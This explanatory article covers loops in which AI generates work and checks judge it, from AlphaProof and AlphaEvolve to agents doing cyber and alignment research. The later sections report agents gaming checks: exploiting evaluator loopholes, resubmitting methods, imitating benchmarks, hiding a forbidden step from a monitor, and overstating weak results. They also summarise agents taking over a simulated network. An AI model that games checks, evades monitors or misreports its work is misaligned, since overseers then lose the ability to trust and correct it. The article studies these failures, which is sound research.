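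AlphaGo Zero's search also finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, whereas filtering complete answers only selects from what the model has already written. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, so some random noise is enough to find good ones that the network overlooked. Yue and colleagues argue that the space of possible texts is far too large for this. A language model has to start from what it learned by predicting text, and most random departures from that produce nonsense.

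Exact scoring carries over best, at least to mathematics with answer keys. Wen and colleagues distinguish the two cases because every legal move in Go is valid, while a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning. A player can also blunder and still win a game of Go, but such luck averages out over millions of games. Faulty reasoning that gets the right answer to a practice problem earns the same reward every time the model repeats it on that problem.

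A Go program that trains by playing itself has an evenly matched opponent. Language models can get closer to this if they keep getting new problems that they solve some of the time. Test-Time Self-Play rewards the proposer for problems that the solver gets right half the time, and *Composition-RL* builds harder problems out of ones that have become too easy. Both need correct answers to the new problems, which Test-Time Self-Play gets by running code and *Composition-RL* gets from the answers to the original problems.

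## Proofs and programs with a mechanical check

A proof checker, unlike an answer key, can confirm a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. A program that measures mathematical constructions can likewise detect one that beats the record. If a wide generator-verifier gap makes loops strong, they should do especially well on these tasks.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A user builds a proof from short commands called tactics. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, and another might simplify an equation. Together the tactics produce a complete logical argument, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step is valid. The tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty argument they produce.

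Lean lets users mark an unfinished part of a proof with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, and either could make a false theorem appear true. When Hubert, Mehta and colleagues built AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, they rejected proofs containing "sorry" and ran a final check that each proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). The false positive rate is then zero for the theorem as written, unless the kernel or the axioms contain an error.

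The kernel cannot check that the theorem as written is the one its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and someone who forgets this can write a false statement while meaning a true one. A theorem can also have contradictory assumptions. If it assumes that n is an even prime greater than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected both disprovable statements and statements with contradictory assumptions in the miniF2F benchmark.

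Translation into Lean is also hard to automate. The team's translator, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems in one attempt. It did better on algebra (81%) than on combinatorics (33%).

Such mistakes matter more when a loop searches hard for proofs, because a mistranslated theorem is often easier to prove than the real one. Suppose a translator gets 60 of 100 statements right, and a prover then proves 20% of those 60 and 50% of the other 40. The prover has produced 32 correct proofs, but only 12 of them prove the intended theorems.

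### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search uses both to choose which branches to explore.

Proofs differ from Go in two ways that required changes to the search. When a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them must be proved, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest. Proofs also have no fixed list of legal moves, so the search samples tactics from the network, and samples more of them at positions it visits often.

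A Go program generates its own training games, but a prover needs theorems to practise on. Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and their translator turned them into about 80 million formal statements, often with several versions of the same problem. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, since a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved. The system randomly attempted either a proof or a disproof and trained on its successes. It prioritized new problems and those it solved only some of the time. The problems it sometimes solved are also the ones that give GRPO a useful signal.

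This training would have taken one of Google's TPU chips about 80,000 days, and the translation another 100,000. The training made the search far more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps, and earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more steps.

When search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof also trained on variations of it, such as special cases and generalizations. This resembles Test-Time Self-Play, but on a much larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of variations per problem. The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation, expressed as time on one chip. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

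| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of practice on variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of practice on variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with a practically perfect verifier, large increases in computation brought modest gains. On the IMO problems, 360 times as much search added about 10 percentage points, and a further thousandfold increase in computation added about 15.

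The gains also depended heavily on the subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Lean checks all three equally well, so the difference must come from the generator. One likely cause is that the translator handled combinatorics badly, which left AlphaProof with fewer good problems to practise on.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. They could not translate one combinatorics problem on the first day. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions with this property". Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

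After two to three days of practice on each, AlphaProof proved three of the five, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. The two it missed were combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, though they took far longer than the contestants had.

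### Programs that a score can rank

Lean's final verdict is only yes or no. Many mathematical questions instead ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible, and a program can measure how good each attempt is. A loop can then improve its candidates in stages. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) both repeat this cycle:

1. **Propose:** The loop shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a modified version.
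2. **Run:** The loop runs the new program, which produces a candidate object.
3. **Score:** An evaluator that the user wrote in advance measures the object.
4. **Keep:** The loop adds high-scoring programs to the pool from which the next round starts.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch among the first systems to get results on open problems using language models. FunSearch found record-breaking cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

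*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) compares FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch modified a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of model calls and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, gives the model more feedback, needs only thousands of calls and benefits from better models.

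Searching among programs has an advantage over searching among objects directly, because an elegant object often has a short description in code and many programs can produce it, while messy near-misses may have no short program. But one model call takes far more computation than changing an object slightly and measuring it again, so direct search can try many more candidates.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore usually asked AlphaEvolve to write programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it can test millions of candidates without calling the model again.

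### What AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

One of the improvements concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593. The true number could be as high as 868. No arrangement of spheres can show that 594 is impossible, so, as with Sudoku, only a positive answer is easy to check.

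Some improvements depended on human advice. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the goal is to cover that range with as few numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. It then lowered the relevant constant from 2.6571 to 2.6390.

In another experiment, on sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve repeatedly fell short of a known result. The researchers then told it only that a construction of the known size existed, and it immediately did better and eventually matched the result. The evaluator was the same in both runs, so the difference came entirely from the generator. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

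A high score doesn't always settle the mathematical question. For one problem on sets containing a line in every direction, researchers scored each construction on many prime numbers, which can't prove that it works for all primes. In three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

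AlphaEvolve also failed to match published results on some problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that it sometimes did poorly when the score did not rise smoothly as candidates improved. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

### Loopholes in the score

An evaluator can measure something slightly different from what its author intended, as incomplete unit tests do, and a loop that selects for high scores tends to find the difference. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function with a certain kind of overlap with shifted copies of itself. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in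 this estimate and got impossibly high scores.

They would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. A program can compute the overlaps of such functions exactly, so there is no integration error to exploit. Other loopholes arose when an evaluator checked only sample points to decide whether a condition held everywhere, such as a function being positive, or when it relied on a cheap language model.

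A loophole that raised a score to just above the record would be harder to notice than one that produced an impossible score, because it would look like a discovery. Someone therefore has to check record-breaking objects by a more exact method. For kissing numbers, rounding could let AlphaEvolve's spheres overlap by a tiny amount. The researchers required the total overlap to be extremely small, then proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

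The evaluator also affects how well the search works even when the evaluator has no loophole. In one problem, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch one another. A natural score is the number of touching cylinders, but that number does not change when two cylinders move closer together without touching. A score that used the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results, which fits Wei's condition that a good check should rank solutions.

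### How much comes from the model

AlphaEvolve's results depend on the model, the loop, the search programs and the user's advice, so it is hard to tell what the loop contributes. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the same simple loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data and writing rules for packing bins. Each run had 30 rounds of ten candidates. The paper measured one-shot ability by the best of 12 independent answers.

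Models with higher one-shot ability tended to finish with better scores, but models that started out nearly equal often finished with very different scores. How often a model's new candidate beat the ones it started from was a better predictor than one-shot ability. Adding this rate to a regression raised the share of variation it explained from 20% to 37%, and one-shot ability then had no statistically significant effect.

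The best models in the loop made frequent small improvements to good candidates. Models that produced more novel candidates did no better on average, because novelty helped only while the search stayed close to good solutions.

Frequent improvements are linked to good final scores partly because a run that keeps improving tends to end high. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced some candidates with ones from a model that had similar one-shot ability but made fewer improvements. The more they replaced, the worse the results were on the 60-city routes and bin packing, though the effect on prompts was weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the two models may have differed in other ways.

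None of this measures how much the loop adds over plain repeated sampling. A run in the loop produced 300 candidates, so the natural comparison is with 300 independent answers, not 12. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 30 tasks and similarly found that stronger models make better use of feedback, but that a model's underlying ability limits how far it can improve its solutions.

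### Comparison with ordinary optimizers

Programmers could search for high-scoring solutions long before language models existed. A black-box optimizer proposes a candidate solution, receives only its score, and uses the scores so far to choose the next candidate. CMA-ES, a popular method, draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the better ones.

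Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, gave three language models and CMA-ES 50 tries each to find the lowest point of an unknown function. The table shows how many problems each side won, averaged over the models:

| Problems | Language model | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invented formulas, two variables | 82 | 18 |
| 100 problems based on physics, two variables | 40 | 60 |
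| 48 standard test problems, two variables | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard test problems, five variables | 13 | 35 |

The language models stayed close to the best point they had found, even when prompted to explore. This strategy worked on the invented formulas, which have many low points, and failed when the lowest point was isolated. A hybrid in which the model could override CMA-ES's proposals beat the model alone by 67 to 33 on the physics problems and by 38 to 10 on the five-variable ones.

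*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* reports a similar ranking on a simpler test function. A language model did better than random guessing but much worse than TPE, a standard optimizer that learns which regions tend to score well. Combining the language model with TPE gave the best average result, but results varied widely between runs.

Redko and colleagues also had models write and revise short programs for graphics processors. When the programs had to handle unusual input sizes, an ordinary automatic tuner produced better programs than the models did about 70% of the time. The number of correct programs generally rose from round to round in CUDA, a common language, but fell in a rarer one. The computer could test and time programs equally well in both languages, so an accurate check isn't enough if the generator can't use the results to write better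 candidates.

Language models do better where their training data contain relevant knowledge. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, had Claude Opus 4.6 tune standard machine learning systems. One task was to adapt a small language model to judge the sentiment of sentences. Claude reached 92.4% accuracy on average after about 9 training runs, compared with 92.2% for TPE after 20. The first round of changes raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and the second by only 0.3 to 0.5.

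A loop that kept a change only if it improved the score did as well as more elaborate methods, though each method was run only three times per task. On an image task, two of the three runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings, which suggests that the model was recalling good standard settings more than discovering new ones. The average run on that task was slightly less accurate than the best of 30 random tries.

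In these experiments, much of the gain came from the model's initial knowledge, and ordinary optimizers often did better where the model lacked relevant knowledge. AlphaEvolve's search programs combine the model's knowledge with ordinary optimization, because the model chooses a method and the program does the numerical work.

### Why the loops are brittle

Even with an evaluator, engineers who build such loops have several choices to make. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 9% of AI agent systems used any automated optimization. The paper suggests that the figure is low because these choices are difficult, and it tests three of the choices.

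The program that the loop starts from can affect its results. One experiment compared a starting program that had a single editable function with one that had several, using two machine learning competitions. In a contest to predict house prices, the best single-function result beat 75.6% of human submissions, compared with 54.6% for the version with several functions. In the other contest, the version with several functions did better, beating 86.6% of human submissions compared with 72.7% for the single function.

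These figures are the best of five runs, which makes them noisy. In the second contest, the average accuracies were almost identical, 79.65% and 79.69%. So some of the apparent effect of the starting program may be luck.

Another choice is how much of a long attempt to show the model before it revises the program. Across eight Atari games, showing it many moves at a time worked better than showing it one in four games, and worse in the other four. No single number of examples to show at once was always best either. So an engineer who can measure the final result exactly may still need many trial runs to find a loop that improves it.

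### Proofs in ordinary language

A version of Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI soon surpassed AlphaProof's silver-medal score, both reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary language. Nobody has to translate the problem into Lean for such proofs, but a person or another model has to read them to check them.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how often that reading goes wrong. A Google DeepMind team tried Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. A verifier, also based on Gemini, narrowed the answers down to 212 candidates, and experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

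The experts rejected 137 of the 200 (68.5%) as fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question in the intended sense. That left 13 (6.5%), and for most of those the solution was already in the literature.

All 200 answers had already passed the Gemini verifier. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments, but it might have accepted many of the 50 answers that misread the problem, if the formal statement had contained the same misreading.

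Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train a better verifier, which lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives the proof a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. They first trained it to match scores from human experts, but it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. They therefore trained it further with a second check on whether the listed flaws were real.

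The verifier then supplied the rewards for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, a problem *Variation in Verification* found with strong generators in general. In response, the team ran many checks on each difficult proof, kept the flaws that further checks confirmed, and used the results to retrain the verifier. By the last rounds, this process had replaced the human experts.

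With many attempts and many checks per problem, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. So a loop can make a model much better at proofs even without a mechanical check. But the system's checks all come from closely related models, which may miss the same errors. Graders of competition problems can also consult known solutions, which don't exist for open problems.

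### Open problems in late 2026

Newer models have solved some open problems, but few within a fixed budget. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported runs on 68 open Erdős problems under the name FrontierMath Erdős. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 2 of them (about 3%) within the fixed budget. The result doesn't show how many it would solve with a larger budget.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and many of them come with Lean proofs. After running the checker on one of these proofs, a reader needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the proof adds no axioms.

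The other manuscripts need a full reading. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, so not all 722 can be counted as established theorems. If an expert needed a week to read each one, 100 unformalized manuscripts would take that person about two years.

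## Agents on long tasks, where the check is slow, partial or disputed

People have to judge unformalized proofs, scientific papers and contractors' work without a mechanical check. Developers increasingly give work that lacks such a check to agents, which are models in a loop that can run commands, read the results and continue for hours or days. How much the loop helps depends partly on whether this work is still easier to check than to produce.

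### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth thinks people overrate checking because they generalize from the wrong problems. Even if NP is larger than P, that shows only that some problems that are easy to check are harder to solve, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

His counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which finish while others run forever. Writing a program that finishes is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it finishes.

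Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make a 12-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. But a customer who receives one can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, anyone who asks for a program that finishes, and gets one they can't follow, can send it back.

They also disagreed about software security. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano attributed this to the attacker's advantage, since a defender has to look everywhere to rule out even one flaw. But he added that once somebody has found a flaw, others can easily confirm it. Suppose a program has 100 parts, one of which has a flaw, and a reviewer has time to examine 20. The reviewer has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If an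 AI system points to the right part, as Christiano expects AI systems to do, the reviewer has to examine only that one.

A commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another doesn't show that none are left. Wentworth himself worried about an adversary, who would look for flaws that the checker misses or can't understand even after an explanation. He noted that nobody would notice an example that fools everyone, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano answered that people can look for flaws that take 1, 10 or 100 hours to confirm. In software, they can also settle an argument about a flaw by attacking the system. He had looked at some entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out.

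Christiano has also claimed that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. For example, testing a computer chip by running programs on it is far easier than building one. Wentworth thinks much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. A customer, for example, can see that a program works without noticing that nobody else will be able to modify it.

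The history of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) gives each side some support. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof for eleven years before somebody found the mistake, but they abandoned the proof once they saw it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He believes most of the things in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. A desk and chair can seem fine at first but make his neck sore after hours of use. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. He expects AI safety research delegated to AI to turn out badly for the same reason.

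Several commenters rejected his account of Christiano, who did not reply there. One pointed out that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. For example, finding the faults in a refrigerator may be hard, but building a better one is probably harder.

### What each view predicts for a loop

We can describe much of this disagreement using the acceptance rates a and b. Christiano's checker sends back anything unclear, including a lot of good work. Suppose it accepts 30% of good work and 1% of flawed work. If half of all work is good, then 97% of accepted work is good, and the loop needs about 6.5 attempts for each piece it accepts.

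Suppose that a fifth of the flawed work looks just as clear and correct as good work, so the checker accepts 30% of that too. The overall false positive rate rises to 6.8%, and only 82% of accepted work is good. Sending back unclear work can't remove these flaws. If the generator learns to win approval, these flaws will probably become more common, because they are the ones that get through.

If Christiano is right, loops should improve agents on many tasks that have no formal check, as long as the agents can explain their work and try again. If Wentworth is right, the work should improve in the ways checkers know to look for, while its other faults remain or get worse. The two views differ least on tasks with an obvious outcome, such as breaking into a computer network.

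### A task whose outcome is obvious

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network, and an agent must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though an earlier AISI paper estimated 14. An agent can usually see whether an action worked, and AISI can count the steps the agent completed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system,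 in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to rank these models, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and no model finished the 32 steps with a limit below 30 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the progress of seven earlier models rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

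Better models increased progress more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Using ten times as many tokens multiplied progress by at most 1.6.

AISI saw a similar curve on shorter security tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens.

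Beyond some budget, though, AISI expects each additional success to take more tokens, and its measurements on difficult tasks fit this. More of the extra tokens go to runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake or pursued an approach that doesn't work. Immediate feedback on each action doesn't necessarily reveal that the whole approach is wrong.

The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task agents can handle. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's earlier description of its suite took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

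In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

The claim about a generator-verifier gap predicts this, but AISI still lists it as an open question. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. If a good answer to a health question takes only a few paragraphs, a large budget may not help, however good the feedback is.

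The network simulation also had no active defenders, and it did not penalize agents for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A failed action used up only tokens, which suits a loop that works by trying again.

### Research with a score

Some research tasks also have automatic scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure.

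For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. One round goes like this:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method and writes the code.
2. Two monitors read the code. One, also based on Opus 4.8, rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. The other rejects methods whose code doesn't match the agent's written description.
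3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if the model's general abilities have clearly declined.
5. The result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model scored s₀ before training and s after it, and a perfect score is 1, this share is

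(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 50%, 50% and 4% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 35% but its geometric mean is 22%. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others. An agent therefore can't get a high score by exploiting a weakness in a single benchmark.

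The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods helped in almost every case.

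When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Several imperfect checks evidently guided them much better than one did, presumably because the checks had different weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning scores are too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmarks give a fairer test of the top methods because the leaderboard did not use them.

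Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could test and revise their ideas in a loop.

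The result suggests that many scored attempts can matter more than a good first idea, because giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

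Resubmitting an unchanged method and keeping its highest score amounts to best-of-n on the verifier's noise. With the same 3-point noise, ten submissions raise the score by 4.6 points on average.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the researchers caught. The monitor that looked for forbidden data ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported a case in June 2026 where cheating made far more difference. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, but the 24-fold difference means the estimate depended mostly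 on how METR treated the cheating.

Cheating is a particular problem for a loop that keeps whatever passes. Suppose an agent solves a long task in 20% of runs and passes the check by cheating in another 40%. Two-thirds of the passing runs are then cheats, so retrying until a run passes still produces a cheat two-thirds of the time. Training on the passing runs would teach the model to cheat more often, a form of the over-optimization that also affects learned reward models.

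Selection will favour cheating whenever cheating is an easier way to pass the check than doing the task, so Wentworth's adversary doesn't need to be a person, or a model that plans to deceive anyone.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about safety research that has no adequate measurement. It argues that such research could go wrong even if no AI system sabotages it, because the results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had found a way to make the next system safe, whereas they would at least know if the agents had failed to find one.

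### Research that somebody has to judge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credits and full access to the web. It could not look up the answers because the papers weren't online. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers as they would a conference submission.

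The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original research, then tested them on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. They presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the two agents to get reviews from AI tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They also left more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

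These results support Christiano's view that recognizing a flaw is easier than producing good work, since AI reviewers found problems that the agents could not fix. They also show that a loop of criticism and revision helps only if the generator can use the criticism to improve the paper. The models in Redko and colleagues' tests had a similar difficulty with graphics programs in the rarer language.

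Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to matter much. To check whether the choice of model and software caused the failures, they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all of them again. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

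Judging the papers took experts days of work, so the study covers only two. A loop that generated 100 papers and kept the best one would need a much faster verifier. Ordinary peer review is faster, but it is inconsistent, according to evidence that Kirgis and colleagues cite. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

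Together, these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, including about half of those the other accepted and about a sixth of those the other rejected. If we take the second committee's verdict as the truth, a is 1/2 and b is 1/6, so acceptance by the first committee triples the odds that the second would accept the paper. That is useful information, but with many attempts it is easy to get a bad paper accepted. A developer who submits ten papers that the second committee would reject has an 84% chance of getting at least one past the first, if the decisions are independent.

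Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could then report the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Generating a paper costs little, so an acceptance is weak evidence that a system reliably does good research.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens in commercial software when AI makes one part of the job much faster. It uses records of which AI tools more than 100,000 GitHub developers used and when, and measures their activity by the number of commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Tools that complete lines of code raised this number by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

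Much less of this activity turned into finished products. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50% but the number of releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In the standard formula for such a process, with AI effort A, human effort H and equal weights, output is

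Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, so does output. Raising A to 2.8, the factor by which commits rose, increases output to 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it only to 1.26. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in one kind of work can bring only a small increase in finished products.

Checking is probably one of the bottlenecks, because people have to review code and decide whether it is ready to release. But people also decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and find customers. The study doesn't separate these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from slow checking. Some of the difference may also come from developers saving smaller changes more often.

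The marketplace figures are similarly ambiguous. People may not have wanted the new apps, or they may have had no more time to spend on apps. Use is arguably the best available check on whether an app was worth making, but it comes months after the code is written and depends on many other things.

### Why a late check makes selection weaker

A check helps a loop less when its results come late, even if they are perfectly accurate. Chen and colleagues' agents could score about 150 methods within two days because each training run took half an hour. If each result took a month, five agents working in parallel would need two and a half years to test as many.

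Running more attempts at once only partly makes up for this delay, because a loop gains most when each round can build on the last. With time for only one round, the loop needs about 3 million candidates to match the 20-bit limit of ten rounds with ten candidates each.

Many important tasks allow only a few attempts, and keeping the best of three moves the answers by at most 0.6 bits. Christiano's remedy of sending back unclear work also takes much longer when each attempt is slow. In the earlier example, the loop made about 6.5 attempts for each piece the checker accepted. If every attempt took six days, as in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, each accepted piece would take nearly six weeks.

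A late verdict is also hard to learn from. Wentworth describes a company where 100 workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, nobody can tell whose part was at fault. A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most one bit of information, while identifying one faulty part among 100 takes nearly seven bits.

The work can instead be checked at intermediate stages. Checking a stage that has no definite outcome of its own requires a process verifier, which is hardest to train when there are few finished attempts.

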